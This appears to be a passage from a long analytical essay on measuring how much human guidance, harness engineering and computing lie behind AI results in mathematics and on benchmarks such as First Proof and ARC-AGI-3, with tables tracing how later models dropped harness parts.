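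This guidance matters most for Problem 4, the only one of OpenAI's five successes with no known autonomous solution from another system. Public models had already solved Problems 9 and 10 without help, Aletheia solved Problem 5, and researchers at Cursor, a software company, produced an autonomous solution to Problem 6. OpenAI's own model may still have needed the guidance on those four problems.

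Scientific American reported that the rules barred human mathematical input. It quoted Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asking how anyone could otherwise judge "how much is human and how much is AI". But nobody enforced such a rule. Other participants also found that they had to guide the AI. *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, by Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, begins its lessons with "One prompt isn't enough."

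### Later rounds without human help

The organizers of First Proof fixed this by running the second round of tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round's autonomy as "not verified" and the second's as "near-guaranteed". Each of the four systems received ten new problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them, with no further interaction. About 30 referees then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) put the best system's score at six or seven.

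First Proof (2026) allowed no human input in its third round, in October 2026. A harness called ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one of the five systems, so current systems can solve many problems of this kind without steering. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to the logs, referee reports and harness code, which let outsiders check most of the effort sheet.

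Grading the answers still takes a lot of human work. Thirty experts met for two days to grade at most 50 solutions. If they all worked both days, that is 60 person-days, or more than one per solution, while GPT-6 Astra's answers cost less than $4 each to produce. People also still choose the questions, a part of research that First Proof deliberately leaves out, along with developing new theories.

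### The guidance behind the Cohen–Lenstra proof

DeepMind's Cohen–Lenstra result of December 2026 is much more important than a typical First Proof lemma, and the human role in it is harder to measure. AM conjectured that whole numbers factor uniquely into primes. Unique factorization can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and the class group measures how badly. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted, among other things, the average number of elements in the class group whose fifth power is the identity. DeepMind's main paper proves that this average is exactly 2 for imaginary quadratic fields.

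The 191-page paper has a section on human–AI collaboration, which 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. The agents in Cogentic made three main advances:

1. They improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, so that the average could grow no faster than a power of a logarithm.
2. They removed the logarithm, which proved for the first time that the average stays bounded.
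3. After the research team pushed them towards the exact value, they showed that the average is greater than 1 and then that it is exactly 2.

Carlo Pagano, the mathematician working with the system, only then understood enough of the proof to identify its central idea. He turned this idea into a method for any odd prime, not just 5, and gave it back to the agents. They used it to find a new proof of a 1971 theorem and the results in a 70-page companion paper. Aletheia 2, another DeepMind agent, used the same approach to improve a bound for the prime 7.

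| Entry | What the published accounts contain |
|---|---|
| Person-hours by expertise | No hours; Pagano is the one named human collaborator |
| Interventions | A push for the exact value, then a general method for further problems; no count or wording |
| Problems tried | The successes; no count of failures |
| Runs per problem | Three successive advances; no count of runs |
| Outputs read | Pagano studied the finished proof; no count of drafts |
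| Computing | No figure |

Radar Digital reports that Cogentic made the discovery and later advances "under Pagano's guidance", which suggests more human involvement than the order of events does. The two can be consistent if the guidance was mainly setting goals. The push for an exact value revealed little about the answer, because Cohen and Lenstra had published the expected value decades earlier, but from it the agents could tell that they should not stop at a bounded average. Pagano's general method is a much larger contribution, but it came after the main theorem, so it counts toward the later results.

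DeepMind probably has the records to fill in more of the sheet. Cogentic keeps a permanent ledger of dead ends and verified intermediate results. Publishing that ledger with the messages people sent would show whether any of their guidance contained a mathematical idea.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The sheet records what people did, but their counterfactual contribution also depends on whether the experts would have found the result without the system and whether the system would have found it without them.

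First Proof comes closest to testing both, because mathematicians solve each problem first and the systems then try it alone. In the second round, the mathematicians also estimated how long their own solutions had taken, but these times were poor predictors of what AI could do. Larry Guth solved Problem 4 in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Problem 5 took three mathematicians four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees.

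Problem 2 shows how a count of human effort can miss earlier work. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, solving a closely related problem about Möbius bands. Three systems solved the new version by adapting his published proof, and several solutions copied its terminology without citing it. Nobody helped during the run, so a sheet limited to the run would record no hours for Schwartz, although the systems might well have failed without his paper.

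Experts could probably have found the four new Erdős results if they had looked. Feng and colleagues conclude that many of these problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty". Aletheia would have produced the same four solutions without the graders, but nobody would have known which of the 212 candidates they were.

The Cohen–Lenstra theorem is different, because specialists knew the problem well and had not improved the bound since 2000. They probably would not have proved the theorem soon without the system. The order of events also suggests that Cogentic could have proved it without Pagano's ideas, provided someone chose the problem and asked for the exact value. DeepMind could test this by restarting the agents several times from their second advance, with no message except an instruction to continue. It could test Pagano's contribution to the companion paper by giving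 the agents the same problem without the general method. Both tests would need a model that was trained before the papers came out and had no internet access.

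## Checking whether the harness works on other problems

An effort sheet records what people did to get one result, but not whether they would have to do it all again for the next one. To find that out, an assessor can freeze the harness and try it on problems its builders had not seen:

1. Save the harness, including its prompts, settings and choice of model, and allow no further changes.
2. Have someone other than the builders choose the new problems.
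3. Run the frozen harness on all of them, along with a plain harness that uses the same model and budget.
4. Record what people supply for each new problem, such as an evaluator, and how many hours it takes them.
5. Compare the harness's advantage on the new problems with its advantage on the old ones.

If the advantage disappears on other problems, the harness was specific to the original one, regardless of how its builders described it. A harness that keeps its advantage but takes an expert a month to prepare for each new problem is reusable only with a lot of human work. The later rounds of First Proof came close to this test, since each system had to answer ten new problems without help.

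Harnesses differ widely in how far they reach.

| Reach | Example | What people supply for the next problem |
|---|---|---|
| One problem | A recording of the winning moves in one game | A new recording |
| One family | AlphaTensor, for matrix multiplication | Little within the family; a new system outside it |
| Any task a program can score | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | An evaluator, a starting program and often advice |
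| Any task | A general coding agent, such as Claude Code | A description of the task |

The first row is a real case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar computer games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation released a "harness" that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves, but would be useless on any other game. It did this to show how little a score on known games can mean.

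### AlphaTensor and FunSearch on later problems

AlphaTensor apparently never got beyond matrix multiplication, and Davis writes, without giving a source, that DeepMind has conceded it was a dead end. If Davis is right, AlphaTensor's methods for multiplying matrices are still just as good, but they are weak evidence that the system could make discoveries elsewhere.

DeepMind had applied FunSearch to only four problems when it announced the system, so it too might never have been used on others. Jordan Ellenberg and colleagues later applied it to two further classes of problems. Ellenberg told Davis that building a version mathematicians could use in practice took "some serious work", mainly by Kit Fraser-Taliente. That work counts as reusable engineering.

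*Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) tests FunSearch on problems further from mathematics. They come from all eight online qualification rounds of Hash Code, a contest Google used to run for small teams of programmers. The problems, such as scheduling self-driving cars, are too hard to solve perfectly, so teams competed for the highest score.

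For each round, people wrote code to read the input, a greedy algorithm and an evaluator, usually about 200 lines in all. FunSearch evolved only the function that scores each possible next step, much as it had for cap sets. The team also changed the harness a little by using a newer, general-purpose model, raising the limits on memory and running time, and adding a switch so that one function could score two kinds of choice. Most of FunSearch's settings stayed the same, but because of these changes this was not a strict frozen-harness test.

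With the evolved functions, the greedy algorithms reached the top 1% of teams in all eight rounds and beat the winning team in five. They never reached the top 1% with their simple starting functions. The human code alone would have ranked very differently from year to year, below the 20th percentile in 2018 but above the 90th in 2022.

The human hours are less certain. Veličković and colleagues think a competent team could write the code in two hours, leaving the other two hours of the contest for FunSearch. For a team of four, two hours of coding is eight person-hours per problem. But the researchers report no timings, and they sometimes reworked the greedy algorithm after studying FunSearch's output. When they limited the search to two hours, the results would still have qualified for the final in six of the eight rounds.

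More recent systems need about the same things from people. *AgenticEvolve* requires a description, a starting program and an evaluator for each new task. With these, the same framework handled bin packing, factory scheduling and finding equations that fit data. It beat OpenEvolve on the first two with each of three models. The researchers chose these tasks themselves, however, so AlphaEvolve provides better evidence that a harness can work on a wide range of problems. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, with a few hours of preparation for each.

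### How a harness overfits

A harness can do well on the problems used to choose it and worse on others. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they used three search methods to design harnesses for questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each harness was a series of calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Each method scored its harnesses on about 100 answers to questions from 2024, including repeated answers to the same question, and kept the best harness.

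On the 2025 questions, the chosen harnesses scored more than 10 percentage points lower. A simple human-written harness lost only about 5 points and did best on the new questions. It gives the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

The 2025 competition was probably harder, which may explain the 5 points that every harness lost. Luck in the selection can explain much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that, for a majority-vote harness, it would take more than 60 runs of each question to bring the standard deviation of the score down to 0.5 points. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with three runs, as in the search, the standard deviation would be about

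0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points.

If a search tries 50 equally good harnesses, the luckiest will, on average, score about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, above its true level. It will lose those 5 points when someone tests it again. This estimate is rough because other harnesses may be more or less noisy than a majority vote, but it is about the size of the extra loss.

One remedy is to test every harness on a small set of questions and retest the promising ones on a larger set. With this procedure, independent sampling found a harness that only matched a majority vote of ten answers on the new questions.

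### The ARC Prize rules

Each ARC-AGI-3 game gives the player a 64×64 grid of coloured squares and some controls, with no instructions or stated goal. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes two kinds of overfitting that the official leaderboard is meant to exclude. A harness is task-specific if its builders knew the public games and then tested it on them, and domain-specific if they built it for this type of game in general. An entry called Reki, for example, had hard-coded rules that favoured exploratory clicks on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. It came second in a round of the foundation's separate prize competition,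 according to ARC Prize (2026).

Before the launch, the organizers ran something close to a frozen-harness test. They hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

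These two results suggest that a harness can help enormously with one new game and not at all with another, which is a good reason to test on many. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes instead that the performance of such harnesses on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones, but TR87 is not one of the three games that were available to the researchers.

The official leaderboard originally gave every model the same short prompt and no special harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that this setup held its models back by discarding their private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest messages when the conversation grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest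 in higher scores, but it did not invent these settings for the benchmark, since ChatGPT and Codex use them too.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses separately. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, identical for all providers, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter allows a company's own features for managing long conversations, such as the two that OpenAI switched on. By default, neither gives the model extra tools such as code execution.

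The gap between the two is large. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the higher score for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, which is probably the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
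| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, so even the ranking depends on the harness. The gap between the harnesses also depends on reasoning effort. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort.

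Comparing scores from different harnesses can make progress look much faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison still shows a large improvement.

The adapter belongs near the general end of the scale, because its features are meant for long conversations of any kind. Many entries on ARC Prize's unverified *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are closer to the bespoke end. It lists scores on the public games of 100% for a harness called Tycho, 99.9% for Retrodict and 99.0% for baseline1. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report a similar score for their harness, Schema. They used a second model to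 rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

Each of these harnesses plays all 25 games, which is evidence that they work across this family of games. But their builders could study the games in advance. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, acknowledge that Tycho, which they helped build, used the full public set to choose its policy. A run on the private games would be a much better test. Subtracting a private score from a public one can't replace that test, because the two sets differ in difficulty and the foundation's own documents are inconsistent about which is harder.

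### Playing Pokémon with fewer aids

Demonstrations of models playing Pokémon raise the same issue, because a harness can include tools made for the game or leave the model with little more than the screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness. This shows that a strong model can finish the game without special aids. Measuring how much such aids help would take a second run with the same model and the aids added.

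*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a closer comparison. Its harness starts with no hand-made tools, memories or game-specific support, and the model writes its own notes, small reusable programs and prompt changes as it plays. On Pokémon Red and Emerald, this setup got through the early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-crafted harness did. The model could evidently replace the missing aids for that part of the games, though the comparison does not cover the endings.

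The team then tested Continual Harness on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, where it scored 20.54% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and cost $774. Another general harness, Hermes, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Hermes completed more levels (70 versus 64), but it used about 15 times as many actions as the human baseline on those levels, compared with 1.5 times for Continual Harness.

The team made three changes to the harness for the new benchmark, so this was not quite a frozen-harness test either. They altered when the harness rebuilds its prompt, added a review after every completed level or lost game, and attached a confidence rating to each remembered rule. All three changes sound useful in other games, which the team could check by running the revised harness on Pokémon again.

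### When the next harness is cheap to build

A harness built for one problem may still come from a general method. If a team can build a good harness for any new problem in an afternoon, it hardly matters that each harness is so narrow. The assessor should then freeze the method (the tools, instructions and people that produce the harnesses) rather than the harness, and count the hours each new harness takes. The Hash Code results would look fairly good on this measure if eight person-hours is a realistic figure.

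The objection is stronger when a model builds the problem-specific part of the harness, since that part is then not human work. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. An assessor who found these programs without a record of who wrote them could easily mistake them for help from a human expert.

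Lehmann and Vahdati tested how well models can do this without people. They gave each model a fixed coding agent, OpenCode, and had the model write a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3. The model then twice played five development games through its harness, studied the results and revised the code. The researchers froze all three versions and ran them on 20 games that had not been used for the revisions. They ran this process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 series of harnesses.

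Before any revision, the harnesses scored about the same on both sets of games, averaging 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the unseen games. After two revisions, the average had risen by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the unseen games. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have helped on the unseen games. Twelve of the 27 final harnesses did worse on those games than the version they started from, although some of these differences were probably noise, since ten runs of a single unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4 points.

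The models could have kept an earlier version at any point, but never did. Choosing whichever of the three versions had scored best on the development games would have raised the average gain on unseen games to 4.53 points. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.

The whole experiment cost at least $18,129, or about $670 per series, including the games, so price was not the obstacle. The quality of the harnesses was much less dependable, with scores on unseen games ranging from zero to nearly perfect. Harnesses that Claude Opus 5 wrote for itself averaged 40 after two revisions, while the same model scores 100 on those games with Tycho. Part of that gap may be because Tycho's builders had used all the public games. GPT-6 Astra's own harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, but they were hardly necessary, since Astra gets 99.9% on the official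 leaderboard with the adapter.

The experiment also separated skill at building harnesses from skill at playing. Harnesses written by GPT-5.6 Sol did not help two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, play better. Scores with harnesses written by Claude Sonnet stayed near zero even when Sol played. Swapping harnesses between models in this way can show which skill a model lacked when it failed with a harness it built itself.

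*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) is more positive and reports clear benefits from automatic changes to a harness on ARC-AGI-3. In its experiments, the agent revises its memory during the scored run, and in one version it also revises its skills and tools. This measures how well the agent adapts to the current game, which can improve greatly even if the changes help little in the next one.

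## Following harness parts into later models

A harness can also lose its value because a newer model no longer needs it, just as GPT-6 Astra hardly needed the harnesses it wrote for itself. In that case, the harness part was a temporary aid, and the original milestone was an early sign of what models would soon do alone. If every later system still has the part, there is less reason to expect models to manage without it soon.

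An assessor can check a part in three steps:

1. Name it precisely. "Human help" is too vague, but "experts wrote the problem in Lean" will do.
2. Find the first system that reached the same standard on the same kind of task without it.
3. Date both results and work out the interval.

The second step is the hardest. The later model has to be tested on new problems, because its training data may include the answers to the old ones. The assessor also has to make sure that the harness part has been removed, not just moved into a product that carries the model's name.

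### Go programs that shed human games and rules

The best-known example comes from DeepMind's programs for the board game Go. In January 2016, DeepMind described AlphaGo, which learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. DeepMind also gave it the rules and a tree search, which looks ahead by following promising moves and the replies to them. AlphaGo Zero, described in October 2017, dropped the human games and learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

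MuZero, from November 2019, also did without the rules when it looked ahead. It used a network that had learned to predict the consequences of moves. It still relied on the real game for the legal moves in the current position and the final result.

DeepMind called its AlphaGo Zero paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. The psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this description in a 2018 paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's designers had built in the rules, a type of network that suits a board, and the method of searching a tree of moves, which the program had not learned from its data. Marcus saw the program's success as evidence for building structure into AI systems, rather than as evidence that they can start from nothing.

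DeepMind's figures support him on the search. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about 10 to 1, and a 2,130-point lead means more than 200,000 to 1. MuZero also kept the tree search.

But the same figures also show some absorption. The first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with its search. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero's network came within 89 points of that without search. A newer model can therefore absorb a harness part at the old standard while the same part still makes a huge difference at the new one, so whether models still need tree search depends on the standard.

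### Asking for the steps

Step-by-step prompting took less engineering than tree search, but for a while it was almost as important for language models. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. On a set of school word problems, this raised the score of PaLM, a large Google model, from 18% to 57%.

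In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The company advised users not to bother asking the model to think step by step. That makes the interval 32 months for problems that need a lot of reasoning. For school arithmetic it was closer to a year, because in early 2023 ChatGPT was already writing out its steps on many arithmetic problems without being asked.

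### The olympiad in ordinary language

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the best case for dating when models absorbed parts of the harness, because each year's problems are new and the standard barely changes. In 2024, DeepMind's system worked from problems stated in formal language and took up to three days on one problem. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit, each scoring 35 out of 42.

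OpenAI described its system as a general-purpose reasoning model. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), it worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, as the contestants did, with no internet access or other tools. Three former olympiad medallists graded the proofs. The model solved five problems and gave no answer to the sixth, and 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. OpenAI's Alexander Wei counted the missing answer as progress because earlier models often failed to recognize when they didn't know something.

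Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, and the olympiad's coordinators graded its work. The company disclosed more help in its announcement. It had trained the model on extra data about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, given it a curated collection of good solutions, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. Deep Think's parallel reasoning is also part of the harness, even though Google sells it and the model together under one name.

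The translation into Lean was therefore gone, and so was the separate geometry engine, since one of the five solved problems was geometry. Some harness remained, at least at Google. Public models needed more, and Huang and Yang had to write a verification procedure to get them to five problems. So the first model to do without a part of the harness can be an internal one that nobody outside the company can test.

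A company could also finish within 4.5 hours by running more chips at once, without using less computing. Feng and colleagues provide better evidence on computing. They report that by January 2026 a newer version of Deep Think needed about a hundredth of the computing to match the July 2025 version on a set of 30 olympiad-style problems. If the fall was steady, the computing needed halved about every four weeks.

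The team ran the model once per problem at each computing budget, with tools switched off, and human experts graded the answers. But Google DeepMind had used the same 30 problems while preparing for the 2025 olympiad, so the ratio may be smaller on unfamiliar ones. The ratio also reflects both the training of a stronger model and other technical improvements, and we can't separate their effects.

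With a simple prompt and a very large computing budget, the January version also solved Problem 6 from 2025, which its predecessor had failed to solve. It fully solved Problem 5 from 2024 too, the snail problem that DeepMind's experts had failed to put into Lean within a day. Feng and colleagues warn that the 2024 problems may have been in the model's training data, and that the 2025 problems had been public for six months. These two successes are consistent with absorption, but they can't show when it happened.

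### Tools that a model must learn to use

Sometimes a harness part does little until the model changes, as Google DeepMind found with web access for mathematical research. Without web access, the model often invented references. When asked about a particular knot, for example, it based its proof on a theorem from a nonexistent paper, for which it gave authors, a journal and page numbers.

In the work on Aletheia, internet access helped only after the model had been trained to use it. The remaining errors were subtler. In one case, the trained model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper does not contain.

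The gain is therefore an interaction between the tool and the training, and the training is much easier to overlook.

By contrast, letting the model run Python code reduced its calculation errors only slightly, and Feng and colleagues suggest that Gemini was already good at these calculations. The model seems to have largely taken over Python's job in the harness, although better mathematical software might still help.

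### What developers disclosed about the proofs of late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid flow can break down, by showing that they can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to "an internal OpenAI system" and then says the company used an internal model. The difference between a system and a model is large here. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the effort at 10,000 agents and 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

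Four weeks later, OpenAI released its 372 results on open problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release does not show that the model had taken over the work of the team of agents within a month, because the problems were different and one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that this result needed far more computing than the others.

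The description "a single agent" may also omit how results moved between agents. The release includes a 62-page answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results in the release, and four other papers cite the zeta function result. A person, a program or the agents themselves may have passed results from one agent to another, and an auditor would want to know which.

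OpenAI disclosed less about its December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the standard sphere in a stricter, smooth sense. The six papers construct counterexamples. OpenAI attributes them to an unnamed internal model, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) mentions no team of agents, search system or computing budget. So we can't tell whether the setup was closer to the single agents used in October or the 10,000 used in September.

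The release also contains two separate arguments. The lead paper uses Khovanov homology to distinguish the new spheres from the standard one, while the Lean proof uses a different method and covers only one counterexample. The Lean proof is enough to disprove the conjecture, but it doesn't establish who or what chose its method, or whether the same run produced both arguments.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where the zeta function equals zero, which controls how far the number of primes can differ from its estimate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work at length.

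Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and found the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His main example concerns Stepanov's older argument for an analogue of the hypothesis. That argument relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a zero is repeated, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. The new proof imitates it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X. By this account, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied much of the mathematics, including a step that he found astonishing.

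The passages that Mowshowitz quotes refer only to "Claude", which could mean one long conversation or a large team of agents. The size of the proof suggests a team. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts it at 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Writing 17 million lines in those 41 days would take almost five lines a second, day and night, not counting reasoning and failed drafts. Ordinary software may have generated some of the code, so this is only a hint. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used, according to *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the personal blog Grey Enlightenment.

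Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, is confident that current AI could not have found the proof alone, citing Alpöge's extensive guidance over months. Alpöge's account supports him that the guidance was important, but nobody has tested whether the model needed it. Anthropic could give the same model the simplified setting and the published October results, with no further advice, and see how far it gets.

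Both of these results used Lean, which the olympiad systems of 2025 had managed without. Few people could check 17 million lines by hand. In 2024, experts had to write the statements for the machine, whereas Alpöge and Claude formalized this proof together. The check still relied on one human-made part, the vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. Reviewers used separate tools to match the proof's conclusion against that statement before endorsing the proof, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains.

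### How long each part lasted

The dates in the table are when developers announced or published each result. "First use" means the first use in the line of systems described here. Tree search, for example, is much older than AlphaGo.

| Part | First use | First unaided result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games, in Go | AlphaGo, January 2016 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 21 months |
| Given rules for looking ahead | AlphaGo, January 2016 | MuZero, November 2019 | 46 months |
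| Tree search, in Go | AlphaGo, January 2016 | None in this line of programs | Open |
| Prompts with worked steps | Wei and colleagues, January 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 32 months |
| Separate geometry engine | AlphaGeometry, January 2024 | Both olympiad systems, July 2025 | 18 months |
| Expert translation into Lean | AlphaProof, July 2024 | Both olympiad systems, July 2025 | 12 months |
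| Large team of agents | Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | Most October 2026 results, on different problems | No clean comparison |

The intervals seem to be getting shorter partly because recent ones haven't had time to become long. A part introduced in July 2024 can't yet show an interval longer than 29 months, and recent parts that models still need don't appear as long intervals. The rows are also famous examples rather than a random sample, and people remember the parts that disappeared. An assessor should therefore add every part of the harness to the table, including those that no model has done without.

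### Where the human work goes

When a model absorbs a harness part, the human work behind it often moves into training. For example, a 2024 chess network from Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind chooses moves without any search, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against people. But its training data came from 10 million games. Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had already evaluated the positions using a search that people built, and the network learned to predict those evaluations.

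The olympiad systems moved human work in a similar way. Three people at OpenAI had worked towards the contest for a few months. Sheryl Hsu, one of them, attributes much of the success to training the model to work on hard problems for a long time and to finding ways to grade outputs that aren't single answers. A proof can't be checked against an answer key, so someone has to decide what makes one good and build that judgement into a grader. Wei graded results from the team's internal tests himself. An inventory of the harness on the day of the contest would include none of this work.

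Human work can also enter a model through its training environment. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games because the rules of Go could score millions of practice games automatically. Lean can also score formal proofs automatically, but its library, Mathlib, took hundreds of people to build. Marcus argues that the recent progress may not carry over to fields such as biology or business because they have nothing comparable to check an answer.

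OpenAI's team would disagree. Hsu says that everything they did for the olympiad was fairly general-purpose and that the company was applying it beyond mathematics. The interview gives no results from other fields, so it can't settle the matter. To find out, someone would have to try the model in a field for which nobody has built graders or environments, and record how much people have to supply before it does well.

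Someone forecasting progress in another field needs to know whether people would have to repeat the work there, which matters less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do today. A developer that says "no harness" should therefore also describe any data, graders and environments it built with the milestone in mind.

### Harnesses that still help the newest models

Several strong models still do better with more harness around them. Two recent examples are ARC Prize's adapter and First Proof's October round, where the ProofCouncil harness beat GPT-6 Astra at about 50 times the cost.

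Google DeepMind built Aletheia because more computing was not enough for research mathematics. Extra computing improved Deep Think's score on a private set of PhD-level exercises, but the score stayed well below the one it reached on olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians also found that errors and fabrications made Deep Think unreliable for longer research arguments. Aletheia beat Deep Think on the PhD-level exercises, as it had on the olympiad-level problems. It offered solutions to fewer than 60% of the exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

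Part of Aletheia's advantage is that it often reports that it couldn't solve a problem. OpenAI's olympiad model showed some of the same ability in 2025 when it left Problem 6 blank. If later models can do this reliably enough without a separate verifier, that part of the harness could become unnecessary, as worked examples in prompts did. To find out, someone would have to give a newer model and Aletheia the same unpublished problems and count the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

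## Writing and reading a disclosure of human involvement

Outsiders can run a baseline or try a public harness on new problems, but only the developer knows how many runs failed or what its staff typed into the prompts. In June 2025, soon after DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, Davis asked for figures on how much human time the results took, how many attempts the team made with different settings, and how much computing it used. Davis wanted these figures for the failures as well as the successes.

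The reported hours show whether experts did much of the work by hand, and the number of attempts shows whether the team had to search for settings that happened to work. The computing budget lets someone else run a simpler method with the same amount of computing. The failures show how often to expect a success.

Developers seem most inclined to leave out failures. DeepMind reported only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve had beaten the best known result, and said it had excluded those where it matched the record "to avoid clutter". Davis points out that readers couldn't tell whether AlphaEvolve had tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions, where the gap between the bounds is especially large, or in other dimensions too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress for at least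 a decade, and mentions that OpenAI tests its models on open problems during development. It doesn't say how many problems were tried, so readers can't tell whether the ten results came from twelve attempts or a thousand.

### Information the team already had

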